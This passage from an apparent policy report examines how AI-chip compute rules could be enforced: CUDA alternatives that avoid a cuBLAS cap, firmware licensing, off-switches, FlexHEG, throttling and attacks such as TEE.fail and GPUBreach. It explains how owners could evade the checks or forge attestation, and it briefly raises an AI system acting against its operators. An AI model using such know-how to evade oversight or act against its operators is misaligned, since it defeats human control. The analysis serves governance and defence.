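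Buyers can avoid Nvidia's checks by choosing AMD chips and ROCm, but people who already hold Nvidia chips cannot switch to ROCm, because it does not run on them. A smuggler with 2,400 H100s would have to sell them and find AMD chips instead. Although AMD's chips do not run Nvidia's checks, the law may still cover them. The US export rule of 2022 set the same performance thresholds whoever made the chip. A government that wanted technical checks on all the chips its rule covers would need one from every manufacturer.

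For years, weak software made AMD's chips a poor alternative to Nvidia's. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark in which AMD's MI300X reached about 620 trillion operations per second, compared with an advertised 1,307 trillion. The MI300X was slower in practice than Nvidia's H100, despite better advertised specifications.

*Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (Zhang, Rahman et al., 2026), a paper from Meta and AMD, suggests that much of this gap has closed. It reports that Meta now trains models on tens of thousands of MI350X GPUs. The paper compares the MI350X with Nvidia's B200 on ten of Meta's production models, using the same number of GPUs and the same batch sizes. On average, the MI350X processed training examples at 101% of the B200's rate, though the figure ranged from 82% to 130% across models.

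These were recommendation models, which choose what Facebook and Instagram users see, and each ran on 8 to 128 GPUs. Meta also limited each B200 to 750 watts so that air could cool it. Each MI350X could draw 1,000 watts, as the standard B200 can.

Matrix multiplication matters more for language models because it dominates their training, and it took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long on AMD's MI350X as on the B200. Meta has trained language models on clusters of more than 2,000 MI350Xs, but Zhang and colleagues leave those results for a later paper.

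### A rule in an open host stack

The same project suggests what would happen to a rule that AMD placed in ROCm, because Meta and AMD modified ROCm's libraries during the work. At first, RCCL exchanged data between GPUs at half the speed of NCCL. The engineers replaced one of its communication protocols, changed how it uses the network and lowered the number of channels it keeps open from 64 to 48, which brought its speed to within 10% to 15% of NCCL's. They also rewrote parts of the matrix library and contributed their changes to the public versions.

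RCCL would be an obvious place to put the cap on fast data exchange between chips that O'Gara and colleagues discuss, but customers have good commercial reasons to rewrite this code. AMD's engineers took part in the work, so it did not test what an adversary could do. Still, anyone can download the source and compile a version without the cap, and a modified RCCL on a customer's server would look ordinary. As with Nvidia, a rule that had to bind the owner would have to go in the GPU firmware, which ROCm also includes.

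### Carrying CUDA programs to other chips

Companies with years of CUDA code do not want to rewrite it for AMD, so AMD offers HIP, a programming interface that closely resembles CUDA. Conversion tools replace each CUDA call in a program's source code with the HIP equivalent, so a call to cuBLAS becomes a call to AMD's library. A HIP program can also run on Nvidia GPUs, but it would then normally use Nvidia's libraries, with the cap in place.

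CUDA programs converted for AMD chips usually run, but often slowly. Nvidia's GPUs handle threads in groups of 32 and AMD's data-centre GPUs in groups of 64, so code written for groups of 32 can waste much of an AMD chip's capacity. Conversion tools also miss embedded PTX, Nvidia's low-level GPU code, according to Spectral Compute's *Ahead-Of-Time Compilation of CUDA for HPC platforms* (2026). A library such as DeepGEMM, which embeds PTX, would therefore take much more work to convert than ordinary CUDA code.

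AI agents now do part of this work. Zhang and colleagues write that agents at Meta compile the converted code, read the error messages and make corrections until it builds. If AMD has no equivalent of a minor CUDA library, the agents can write a substitute. Other agents tune the result. One attention routine took twice as long on the MI350X as on the B200. An agent then rewrote it, which cut the time from 32 to 14 milliseconds and made it 15% to 20% faster than on the B200. Meta reports a success rate of over 80% for the agents on dozens of routines.

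Spectral Compute, a small London company, sells a compiler called SCALE that compiles unmodified CUDA source code for AMD's chips. The company has written its own versions of CUDA's programming interfaces, and it either rewrites Nvidia's libraries or connects programs to AMD's equivalents. The company says SCALE covers all of cuBLAS, 90% of the runtime's interface and 70% of the driver's. The list does not mention NCCL, which large training jobs depend on.

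In May 2026, Spectral Compute tested SCALE on Rodinia, an older collection of mostly scientific programs. On an MI300X, SCALE was on average 6.19 times as fast as HIP and was faster in 10 of 14 programs. Its best result was 33.8 times as fast, and if the average is an arithmetic mean, that one program contributes more than a third of it. On Nvidia's B300, programs compiled with SCALE ran at 98% of the speed of those compiled with Nvidia's compiler. These figures come from the seller and are weak evidence of how SCALE would perform in training a language model.

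ZLUDA runs compiled CUDA programs, so the user does not need the source code. The ZLUDA project promises "near-native performance" on AMD's desktop GPUs from the Radeon RX 5000 series onwards. Spectral Compute, a competitor, notes that ZLUDA does not support AMD's data-centre chips. Version 6, released in June 2026, added support for effects in older games, but the project has lost its commercial funding and is again its developer's hobby, according to Tom's Hardware's *CUDA emulator for AMD GPUs Zluda loses funding with v6 release*. For now, ZLUDA is not a realistic way to move a training cluster.

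### What the licence forbids

Nvidia has tried to restrict translation by contract. Its CUDA licence forbids users to decompile the output of its tools to translate it for another company's hardware. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia bans using translation layers for CUDA software* reported that the clause had been online since 2021 and that Nvidia later added it to the licence text installed with CUDA 11.6. The article suggested that Nvidia had ZLUDA and some Chinese GPU makers in mind. Nvidia's *EULA* (2025) for CUDA 13 still contains the clause.

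The licence's wording covers compiled programs, which ZLUDA translates, while HIP's conversion tools and SCALE start from developers' own source code. Spectral Compute also says in *Unpacking SCALE* (2024) that it did not base its compiler on any of Nvidia's tools. The licence also allows developers to use the CUDA toolkit only for applications that run on Nvidia GPUs, so a company that uses Nvidia's compiler to prepare a program for an AMD chip may breach the licence even if it doesn't decompile anything.

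Other licence terms would help to protect a cap in cuBLAS. Users may not modify the library, reverse engineer it, or bypass its security and authentication mechanisms, and they must obey US export law. Nvidia can end the licence of a customer who breaks these terms. But the licence does not require customers to use the library, and they can multiply matrices with Triton instead without modifying or bypassing cuBLAS.

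The table applies the cap to each substitute. An independent driver such as tinygrad's would avoid it too.

| Substitute | Chip | Needs Nvidia's driver | Avoids a cap in cuBLAS | Recent performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triton | Nvidia | Yes | Yes | 80–95% of cuBLAS in matrix multiplication |
| PTX written by AI | Nvidia | Yes | Yes | Level with Triton in 16-bit matrix multiplication |
| SCALE | Nvidia | Probably | Not if the program still calls Nvidia's cuBLAS | 98% of Nvidia's compiler on Rodinia (B300) |
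| ROCm with HIP | AMD | No | Yes | 101% of a B200 on Meta's recommendation models, 59–77% in matrix multiplication (MI350X) |
| SCALE | AMD | No | Yes | 6.19 times HIP on Rodinia, by the seller's average (MI300X) |
| ZLUDA | AMD desktop GPUs | No | Yes, if it sends the calls to AMD's library | No figures for AI training |

### What CUDA's hold on developers can enforce

Companies may not use a substitute even if one exists. Most developers treat CUDA as inseparable from Nvidia's hardware, TechSpot wrote in 2026, and moving to AMD's chips took Meta a lot of work. Meta began running finished models on them in 2024. Zhang and colleagues, in a paper with 58 authors, describe Meta training production models on them too, and know of no earlier report of a company its size doing so. Converting the code was not enough, so they also changed the models to use the MI350X's larger memory, and one model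 ended up 1.5 times as fast as its first converted version. A smaller firm without help from AMD's engineers might well decide to put up with a rule it disliked rather than switch.

AI is making it easier to prepare software for new chips. Meta says its agents cut the time to tune a routine by a factor of ten, and Costa and colleagues also expect AI to reduce the time and engineering effort required. A 2024 estimate of how much developers depend on CUDA is therefore probably too high by now, and a rule that relied on that dependence would become less effective each year even if nobody tried to get around it.

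CUDA ties developers much more to Nvidia's chips and programming platform than to cuBLAS. A company can replace only the matrix routines and keep its GPUs, network, driver and nearly all of its code. The expense of moving to AMD will probably keep firms with Nvidia, but it does not stop them from avoiding the cap by replacing those routines.

The cap would probably work on a company that intends to comply. PyTorch uses cuBLAS by default, so an engineer could not exceed the quota by accident. Exceeding it on purpose would require switching to different matrix routines, and an auditor could find that change in the company's code or a colleague could report it. If the law limits the amount of training and not just the use of cuBLAS, exceeding the limit would also be illegal whichever library the company used.

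## What has to be enforced in the chip's own firmware

A quota in cuBLAS restrains only companies that intend to comply. To bind the others, at least part of a rule has to be enforced in the chip, and the licence rule is a good case for working out how much. *Secure, Governable Chips* (CNAS, 2024) and *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (Kulp et al., 2024), a RAND working paper from the same month, both outlined such a scheme, known as offline licensing. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) turned it into a design simple enough for a chip maker to deliver as a firmware update.

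### A licence for 10<sup>15</sup> clock cycles

Petrie's licence is a file with three fields: the number of clock cycles it allows, the ID of the one chip it is for, and a licence number. The regulator signs the file with its private key. The matching public key is part of the firmware, so the manufacturer's signature on the firmware protects the key from being replaced.

The design meters clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's circuits, because every AI chip can count them and they closely follow the time in use. A rule that only switches chips on or off needs nothing finer. The chip goes through these steps:

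1. Secure boot confirms that the manufacturer signed the firmware.
2. The firmware looks in the chip's permanent memory for a licence and makes four checks: the ID matches this chip, the licence number is higher than any the chip has used before, the allowance is a sensible figure (not negative, for instance), and the signature matches the regulator's key.
3. If no licence passes, the chip reports that it has none and refuses to compute.
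4. If one passes, the chip records the licence number as used and adds the allowance to a meter.
5. The meter counts down while the chip runs. When it reaches zero, the chip halts and goes back to step 2.

In step 4, the chip has to record the licence before starting work. If it started work first, a power cut in between would leave the licence looking unused.

Petrie's sample licence allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles but doesn't specify a clock rate. At 1.755 billion cycles a second, a plausible speed for a GPU of the H100's generation, the licence would last about 570,000 seconds, or 6.6 days. On an A100 running at 1.41 billion cycles a second, it would last 8.2 days. A regulator that wanted every chip to report back equally often would have to set a different allowance for each model.

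At 6.6 days per licence, a cluster of 100,000 chips needs about 15,000 new licences a day, which software can request and install. But the regulator cannot recall a licence it has issued. Petrie would let chips store several licences so that work isn't interrupted. A chip with four stored could run for almost four weeks after the regulator stopped issuing them. He suggests that regulators ask for attested proof that a chip has used its old licences before they issue more.

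An owner might also interfere with the meter. As a defence, Petrie proposes taking several readings, for example from different clocks on the chip, and comparing them. If they disagree, the chip must discard the rest of its allowance, because a check with no consequence would not deter anyone.

### The same check in a kernel module

If Nvidia left the chip unchanged and put the whole procedure in its kernel module on the host, the code could be nearly identical, but every step would depend on something the owner controls.

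| Step | In signed firmware | In a kernel module |
|---|---|---|
| Load only approved code | The chip checks the manufacturer's signature | The owner chooses which module the operating system loads |
| Match the chip's ID | The firmware reads the ID from the chip's own memory | The module trusts an answer that other host code can change |
| Check the regulator's signature | The key is inside the signed firmware | The owner can replace the key |
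| Record used licences | The record is in memory that only the chip can write | The record is on a disk that the owner can restore to an earlier state |
| Count down the allowance | The chip counts and subtracts | The module subtracts |
| Halt | The chip stops computing | The module stops sending commands, and the chip accepts them from another module |

Most of these weaknesses can be at least partly fixed. The chip could sign its ID and cycle count, and the regulator could keep the record of used licences on its own server. The module would then detect quite reliably that a licence had run out.

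It still could not stop the GPU. In step 3 the module blocks the chip from starting, but the chip itself does not enforce the block, so owners can instead load an older release from Nvidia, an edited copy of the open-source module, or an independent module such as Hartford's. Improving the earlier checks does not help, because a different module never runs them.

### Dividing the work between chip and host

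Whether each remaining part can be left to the host depends on who loses if the host sends false information or none. If the host fails to deliver a licence, the chip runs out of allowance, and if the host alters a licence, the signature no longer matches. The owner loses in both cases, so the host can carry licences without being trusted. If the host kept the meter, false readings would benefit the owner, so the meter has to be in the chip.

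By this test, six things belong inside the chip:

- **The signature check**, together with the regulator's public key. The key need not be secret, but the owner must not be able to change it.
- **The usage counter**, because an owner who could reset it would need only one licence.
- **The record of used licences**, for the same reason.
- **The halting action**, which has to work on the chip whatever software is on the host.
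- **The minimum firmware version**, without which the owner could load a release from before the rule.
- **The identity key**, which signs the chip's attestation reports. The licence check needs only an ID that the owner cannot alter, but the regulator also needs proof that a particular chip has the new firmware and has used its licences. The manufacturer keeps a list of the matching public keys.

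The host can do everything else: send requests, store licences until the chip needs them, show how much allowance remains and warn the operator before it runs out. It doesn't need an internet connection. For chips cut off from outside networks, Petrie suggests the owner could collect the IDs and email them to the regulator.

He would have a regulator approve the licences, since a chip maker has a commercial reason not to turn customers down. The chip maker could still distribute the signed files from its existing servers.

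An expired licence need not stop a GPU completely. In the RAND paper, according to Ansari, the GPU falls back to 1% of its performance, so 10,000 GPUs with expired licences would have the computing power of 100 licensed ones. The paper compares this with Intel On Demand, through which Intel charges customers to unlock features of processors they already have.

### Secure boot on the H100, and old firmware

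The H100 NVL, a version of Nvidia's H100, has a security device called the CEC that authenticates the firmware in the card's ROM before the GPU may boot from it, according to a March 2024 Nvidia product brief quoted by Petrie. The CEC also provides rollback protection and key revocation, which lets Nvidia cancel a leaked signing key. Rollback protection requires permanent memory that the owner cannot rewrite. The record of used licences needs the same kind of memory, so Petrie thinks the H100 could support licensing without new hardware.

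Nvidia built these features for cloud companies whose customers share machines. According to the RAND paper, as quoted by Ansari, the features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack".

The passage in the brief covers the firmware stored on the card. If the licence check were in the GSP firmware, which the host supplies at each start, the chip would have to enforce a minimum version for those files too.

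Some older GPUs can run without the GSP firmware. A licence rule would also have to block this mode, so that the chip starts disabled and only the licensed firmware can enable it.

Raising the minimum version stops honest owners from going back to the previous release if an update causes faults in a large cluster. It would harm Nouveau users more, because their GPUs would stop working until volunteers adapted the driver to the newer firmware.

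Owners can keep flawed firmware by never installing the fix, so Petrie recommends testing it thoroughly before release and paying bounties to researchers who report flaws privately. To give chip makers a reason to get the code right, he suggests that they pay the bounties or that governments relax export controls on chips in which nobody finds a serious flaw.

### Scarce memory and chips already sold

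The safest place to record used licences is in eFuses, the same one-way memory that holds the minimum firmware version. Petrie guesses that a chip has only tens or hundreds of unused bits there. If each licence uses up one bit, a chip with 100 spare bits could receive a new licence every 18 days over a five-year service life. With 20 spare bits, each licence would have to last three months, and a smuggled chip could run for up to three months on its last licence.

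Restarts make the shortage worse. In Petrie's minimal design, the chip loses its remaining allowance when the power goes off, but it has already recorded the licence as used. Each restart therefore uses up a licence and a bit of memory, and operators of large clusters restart servers regularly for repairs and updates.

Petrie's alternative doesn't need the record. At start-up the chip generates a random number, the owner sends it to the regulator, and the regulator signs a permit for that number only. An old permit is useless because the next number will be different. But the regulator has to answer every time a chip starts, so an outage on its side would leave chips idle.

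Petrie estimated in 2024 that, for chips already in use, a chip maker could build a proof of concept in three months and a sturdier version in six. New chips could leave the factory with the licensing firmware and a minimum version setting that blocks older firmware. Owners of existing chips would have to install the new firmware themselves. Governments might compel them by law or make the update a condition for buying more chips, and the manufacturer could make the warranty depend on it. Attestation would then show which chips had the new firmware.

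None of these incentives would work on a smuggler, who has no warranty and no prospect of an approved purchase. Licensing by update could therefore stop chips diverted after the update, but it would not reach most of those already diverted.

### What firmware can tell about a workload

Unlike a licence, a ban on training large models depends on what the chip is running, and firmware is poorly placed to enforce such rules.

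Firmware could probably measure how much arithmetic a GPU had done, so access is not the main obstacle. Petrie and Aarne cite reports that each Nvidia GPU contains 10 to 40 small general-purpose cores, and that the GSP can reach everything in the GPU, including the memory controllers. The H100 also has counters for arithmetic operations, memory accesses, power and NVLink traffic, which the RAND paper proposes to adapt for governance, according to Ansari.

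Establishing what the arithmetic was for is harder. Ansari reports that classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, but they used data from the whole cluster, including its power draw and network traffic. Firmware on one GPU can measure only that GPU's share of a job, which may be spread over thousands of GPUs. Nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against owners who disguise their work.

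Checking an owner's account of the job would take much more computing power than a management core has. Petrie and Aarne consider a processor that could repeat the work of one streaming multiprocessor, the unit in which a GPU does its arithmetic. A Blackwell chip has 192 of these units, so the checking processor would need roughly 1/192 of the whole chip's computing power. For current chips, it is more realistic to have auditors check the account by examining records of the work, and to use the firmware only to cut off chips whose owners fail the audit.

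### Embedded off-switches

Firmware licensing depends on one secure boot check and one halting mechanism, so an attacker who defeats either can use the whole chip without a license. In a later paper, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie proposes replacing the single check with thousands of security blocks. For example, a block might steer data packets left or right. If it stops, the packets are misrouted and the chip produces wrong results.

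Each block starts with an allowance of zero when the power comes on. The block generates a random number, which the owner sends to the regulator, and accepts only a licence signed for that number. The allowance then falls by one with each operation. The block needs no record of past licences, which removes the memory shortage. It holds only a public key, built into the circuit, so it contains no secret for an attacker to extract.

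An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks, one at a time, without damaging the circuits beside them, and then do the same on the next chip. The work therefore grows with each chip attacked, unlike with host software or ordinary firmware. Auditors would have to confirm from the chip's layout that no useful path through the chip avoids the blocks. Petrie also suggests mixing several block designs, some of them without public-key cryptography, so that one mathematical breakthrough would not open them all.

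Each block needs about 9,000 logic gates, or just under 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would need about 400 million transistors, 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Ansari thinks the budget for each block looks tight. The estimate largely leaves out protection against power analysis and induced faults, which makers of smartcards and payment terminals have found takes up considerable space.

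If every block in a 100,000-chip cluster needs its own signed licence, each renewal also takes a billion signatures, compared with 100,000 for firmware licensing. Computers can manage that many.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

Off-switches only control whether a chip may run. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) would also let a developer prove what its chips had done. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) argues that governments can impose safety rules effectively only if they can be sure that no credible attempt to break them would succeed.

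The design has two parts. A guarantee processor monitors how the chip is used and checks that use against rules that the agreed parties can update. A secure enclosure protects the chip and the processor from tampering, either by making tampering visible to inspectors or by permanently disabling the chip. In the version that Petrie and Aarne favour for strong guarantees, all data entering or leaving the chip passes through a buffer that the guarantee processor controls, so the checks do not require trusting the chip's own firmware.

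The guarantee processor could be much simpler than a GPU, and its designers could publish the plans without revealing a chip maker's secrets. Outsiders could then inspect the design, which they cannot do with GSP firmware. For parties that distrust each other's factories, Petrie and Aarne suggest using three processors from different manufacturers that vote on each decision.

They aim to add no more than 1% to 2% to costs in ordinary circumstances, or about 5% where regulation demands the system. These are targets, not estimates for a finished product. The time required may be a bigger drawback than the added cost. They estimate that adding the hardware to all leading chip designs would take one to four years, and that older chips would stay useful for frontier AI for another 2.7 to 3.9 years after that, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years.

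A guarantee processor in a replacement network card could arrive sooner and work with existing GPUs, but an attacker could separate it from the chip more easily. IBM and Private Machines sell small security modules with the highest US government rating for physical protection, and nobody has publicly broken the current ones. Sealing an AI chip in an enclosure would also be a problem because the enclosure would have to let out a lot of heat.

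CNAS proposed a similar path for its own design, a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The first generation would only show evidence of tampering, and later ones would move towards preventing it.

### Slowing a chip instead of stopping it

Ma, Forzani and two colleagues at Princeton University studied the halting action in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026). They wanted an option between full speed and shutdown, mainly for cases where an AI system with wide access to its host might be acting against its operators. A shutdown would also stop every other program on the chip.

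Their four limits all act on the GPU's memory system. Three reduce the size or speed of the L2 cache, a store of recently used data that the whole chip shares, and one restricts access to the small memories beside the arithmetic units. The team tested them in a detailed simulation of an A100 running language models. Cutting the cache to an eighth of its size slowed prompt processing by 80% but text generation by only 3%. Making the cache respond eight times more slowly slowed generation by 80% and prompt processing by 3%.

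Most of the six other GPU programs, for tasks such as scientific computing and graphics, slowed down much less. By contrast, switching off some of the chip's cores slowed almost every program. The slowest-acting limit took about 80,000 clock cycles to reach its full effect, which is less than 60 microseconds on an A100.

Each limit needs about 10,000 flip-flops (circuits that store one bit) or fewer, a negligible number on a GPU. Users of Nvidia's CMP 170HX mining card recovered half of its 32-bit speed by changing their programs, which gives some reason for caution. Ma and Forzani argue that rewriting programs would help little against these limits, since the matrix routines they tested already adapt to the memory available. That is plausible, because every method of multiplying large matrices has to fetch the data, but they did not simulate training or test routines written to evade the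 limits.

They also don't specify what would trigger the limits. The trigger could be a detector on the chip or a signed order from an outside authority. A signed order would need the same keys and signature checks as a licence. In a licensing scheme, the limits could replace the complete halt.

Ansari's April 2026 taxonomy rates 20 governance mechanisms on a scale from currently deployable to speculative. The second-lowest rating, "Requires R&D", means a mechanism is technically plausible but has no working prototype.

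| Design | What it adds | Cost given by its designers | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing in firmware | A halt that host software cannot lift | Three to six months of development | Hardware-enforced licensing requires R&D (Ansari); within a year (Petrie) |
| Embedded off-switches | Thousands of checks to defeat on every chip | About 0.5% of an H100-sized chip | Requires R&D |
| FlexHEG | Proof of what the chip did, rules that can change, response to tampering | Target of 1–2% of total cost | Requires R&D; a prototype measures power |
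| Memory throttling | Many levels between full speed and a halt | About 10,000 flip-flops per limit, or fewer | Simulation only; later than Ansari's ratings |

### The dispute over kill switches

In 2025 Nvidia was under pressure to add controls to its chips for Washington while showing Beijing that it had none. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act that May, which would require advanced AI chips to have "chip security mechanisms" before export, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. That summer a Chinese regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in its chips, MLex reported in *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025).

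The company's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., answered both in NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. He wrote that its GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", and pointed out that they run in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars. TweakTown's *NVIDIA on its AI GPUs* summarises the argument that built-in controls would create security risks, undermine trust and harm American interests, and that software features that users control are preferable.

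Nvidia's preferred alternative suits customers who want to protect or monitor their own machines, but it cannot enforce a rule against a chip's owner, for the same reasons the kernel module could not. The objection about hospitals and aircraft is easier to answer, because a rule could cover only the most powerful data-centre chips. O'Gara and colleagues cite an estimate that these made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023.

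Licensing carries a real security risk. An attacker who stole a licensing key could run chips without permission, which would defeat the rule, but could not shut down other people's chips, as someone with the key to a kill switch could. However, if someone destroyed the licensing keys or cut off the regulator's servers, every chip would stop once its allowance ran out. Petrie proposes keeping backup keys in several countries, issuing licences that last for days, and delivering them by satellite or on a storage device in an emergency.

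Nvidia's signing key already gives the company much of the power that critics fear. Nvidia could sign firmware that stops its chips from working, and customers who installed it would depend on Nvidia for a replacement. But customers can examine an update and delay installing it, whereas under licensing an outside party could stop their chips by not renewing a license.

Loss of trust would hurt sales, particularly in countries that already suspect American chips. Rohlf likens the approach to digital rights management, the technology publishers use to control films and games after sale, and few buyers would welcome that in a machine costing tens of thousands of dollars. Supporters of chip controls would offer buyers and sellers something in return. In a December 2024 primer, CNAS proposed exempting chips with approved security features from new export restrictions. Similarly, rebuilding.tech's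 *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* would extend controls only to less secure chips. A buyer in a third country might then prefer a licensed chip to no chip, although such exemptions offer nothing to buyers who can already get unrestricted chips.

Abuse by the key holders is the hardest objection to answer with engineering. According to Ansari, Lennart Heim (a co-author of the RAND paper), Markus Anderljung and Haydn Belfield have warned that intrusive controls on computing could infringe civil liberties and that centralising control could entrench those who already have power. Most leading chip designers are American, so a US regulator with the only licensing key could threaten to idle data centres in allied countries during a trade dispute. Ansari therefore rates remote disablement as technically a matter for R&D but politically speculative.

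The usual reply is to split the key among several regulators. Petrie suggests that a chip could require signatures from perhaps two-thirds of an approved group, so that no government could issue licences alone. But a blocking minority could then stop everyone's chips by refusing to sign. Ansari found no prototype of such shared control over training runs, and no settled answer on who should choose the signatories or what should happen when one of them does not respond.

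## Security research on firmware, attestation and trusted hosts

Firmware licensing, off-switches and guarantee processors all put the decisive check below the driver, in code and keys that the owner is not supposed to reach. Security researchers have tested such protections for years, but usually to find out whether one cloud customer can spy on another, or whether a cloud company can spy on its customers. A chip rule has to hold against the owner of the machine, so a serious attack on a shared GPU may hardly affect it, while the theft of one signing key could defeat it.

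### Faults in GPU memory

The GPUBreach attack, which Lin and colleagues at the University of Toronto published in May 2026, mainly threatens people who share a GPU. The researchers attacked an RTX A6000, a workstation card that cloud companies also rent out. They needed no special equipment and no privileges beyond running an ordinary CUDA program. By inducing faults in the card's memory, that program gained access to the data of every other program on the GPU. The researchers used it to steal cryptographic keys and to alter the cuBLAS code in GPU memory, which cut the accuracy of AI models from as much as 80% to zero. They then used the GPU to gain full administrator rights on the host.

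An owner already has administrator rights, and with them the kernel module's control over the GPU. None of the demonstrations changed the GSP firmware or extracted any of the chip's own keys, so a licence check in signed firmware would still have worked. But they weaken the case for relying on a cloud company's driver to enforce a rule on customers, because that works only while the customers lack administrator rights.

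Lin and colleagues ran the attack with the card's error correction turned off. Error correction slows such cards by up to 10% and uses about 6% of their memory, and two cloud companies the researchers looked at left it off by default. Data-centre GPUs such as the H100 use a different type of memory. Nobody had yet shown these faults in that type, but Nvidia's security notice lists Hopper and Blackwell among the generations that may be vulnerable.

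### The 2022 theft and the value of a signing key

In February 2022 the hacking group LAPSUS$ broke into Nvidia's network and took, by its own account, about a terabyte of data, including driver and firmware files. It threatened to publish them unless Nvidia removed the cryptocurrency mining limit from its cards and made its drivers open source. Nvidia confirmed that the hackers had taken employees' login details and proprietary information. The leaked files included source code and two certificates for signing Windows drivers. Both certificates had expired, but Windows still accepted some drivers signed with them, and within days criminals were using the certificates to pass off malware as Nvidia's software.

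Chip owners didn't need the certificates, since they can already run an altered driver. There is no public evidence that the thieves obtained the keys for GPU firmware. If they had, anyone with a copy of a key could have signed firmware that lacked a licence check, and every chip that trusted that key would have run it.

Nvidia can revoke a leaked key on the H100, but a smuggler would not install the revocation. A company can make its signing keys harder to steal by keeping them in dedicated hardware that never releases them.

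### A driver inside a protected virtual machine

The best reply to the argument from the owner's control is to take part of the host away from the owner. Nvidia's Confidential Computing already does something like this for cloud customers. It runs the driver inside a protected virtual machine, whose contents the host's operating system can neither read nor alter. Gu and colleagues reconstructed much of the process on the H100, and *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes it for the next generation. In outline:

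1. The host's CPU starts the protected virtual machine and encrypts its memory with keys that the host's software never holds. Intel calls its version of this TDX, and AMD calls its version SEV-SNP.
2. The GPU starts in a confidential mode, and a security processor inside it sets up a protected region of GPU memory.
3. The driver in the virtual machine and the GSP agree on a shared secret, from which they derive keys to encrypt the traffic between CPU and GPU. On systems with several GPUs, Blackwell also encrypts the NVLink traffic between them.
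4. The CPU signs a report on the software in the virtual machine, and the GPU signs a report on itself. The GPU's signature depends on an identity key that Nvidia burns into the chip's fuses at manufacture and that only the security processor can read.
5. A remote party verifies both reports, and the GPU releases its session keys only if they pass.

A regulator could apply a chip rule this way by approving one virtual machine image that contains both the driver and the check. The owner would still administer the host but could not edit that driver without changing the attestation report.

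However, the GPU also works without Confidential Computing. An owner could turn the mode off and load an ordinary driver, unless the GPU's firmware blocked the chip from running without an approved report. This would be another fail-closed check, much like offline licensing. The protected virtual machine could still be useful alongside this check for rules that change often or need more computing power than the GSP has.

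As *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) points out, attestation proves which code the machine loaded, but that code may still have flaws. A regulator would therefore have to examine the approved driver carefully, including the closed user-space part.

### Why the owner's physical access is out of scope

According to Gu and colleagues, Confidential Computing is designed to protect against an attacker who can control the host's operating system and start-up firmware, intercept traffic between CPU and GPU, replace the GPU's firmware, or unplug the card and move it. The stated protection excludes sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip's package to probe the connections inside. It also excludes denial of service, since whoever runs the host can always switch it off. That gap does not weaken a licence rule, because an owner who switches off the host loses the use of the chip.

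AMD's CPU design makes a similar exception. *AMD SEV-SNP* explains that the design relies on whoever holds the running machine not to attack the hardware. In a cloud, that is usually the same company whose administrators the design is meant to keep out. Relying on the company can still make sense, because although it may not be able to vouch for every administrator, it has little reason to let anyone take its servers apart to spy on a customer.

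A rule enforced on AI chips reverses these incentives, because the owner has the machine, the time and a reason to break the protection. NVIDIA's documentation describes one deployment for AI laboratories that run dedicated hosts. It keeps the infrastructure's owner out of the laboratory's work but treats the laboratory's own administrators as trusted, even though a cap on training would have to restrict them.

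### Physical attacks on the host's reports

The Hacker News (2025) reported an attack called TEE.fail in October 2025, a few weeks after two others, WireTap and Battering RAM. Intel (2025) describes the earlier two as specific to its third-generation Xeon processors with DDR4 memory. TEE.fail works on current servers with DDR5.

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports an attack that needs physical access to the server and less than $1,000 of second-hand equipment. Earlier work had put the price of a comparable set-up at about $170,000. The researchers observed traffic between the processor and its memory and extracted an Intel attestation key from a fully updated machine that still had trusted status. With that key they could sign false reports about any protected virtual machine. They also extracted signing keys from a protected virtual machine on AMD's newest server processors.

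Chuang and colleagues attacked Nvidia's system through the host, without extracting a key from a GPU. According to Intel's documentation, a GPU is not a complete protected environment by itself, because the CPU's virtual machine supplies the measurements needed to establish trust in the GPU. The researchers presented a GPU report from a different computer as their own, passed the Confidential Computing check, and ran GPU work with no protection.

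How much TEE.fail weakens a rule on AI chips depends on where the rule is enforced. If a driver inside a protected virtual machine enforces it, an owner using this attack could run any driver and show the regulator a valid-looking report for the approved one. TEE.fail does not defeat a licence check in the GPU's own firmware, because that check does not depend on the CPU's report and the regulator can ask for a signature from one particular chip.

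Intel repeated in its statement that such physical attacks are out of scope, and AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigation for the same reason. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel also indicated that no update could change the memory encryption in its existing processors.

They suggest that users accept only processors known to be in secure buildings, and some services are adopting this approach. It suits a customer choosing between cloud companies, but a regulator would have to secure the owner's own building, probably with inspectors. Ansari proposes that governance hardware should at least show when someone has tampered with it. That standard is also hard to meet here, because an ordinary server has no seal around its memory and an attacker could remove the equipment after extracting the key.

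Some attacks of this type need only software. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes one on Milan, the first generation of AMD server processors with SEV-SNP. AMD had tied each attestation key to a firmware version so that reports would reveal outdated firmware. But an attacker who could run code on outdated firmware could extract the root secret behind those keys, and then make an insecure processor attest that it was up to date.

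This matters for any licensing scheme that relies on updates to fix flaws. If an owner can run an old, flawed release even once, and that release can access the chip's root secret, later updates may not restore trust in the chip. Rollback protection therefore has to be in place before anyone finds the flaw.

### WarpGuard and the work sent to the GPU

Even when the protected virtual machine stays secure, the attestation reports describe the software at start-up, not the routines the GPU runs afterwards. *WarpGuard*, a July 2026 paper by Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, most of them at Nvidia, describes software that provides part of this missing record. The work is intended for robots and other safety-critical machines. In one example, an attacker replaces a robot's obstacle detector with another legitimate model that nearly always reports a clear path.

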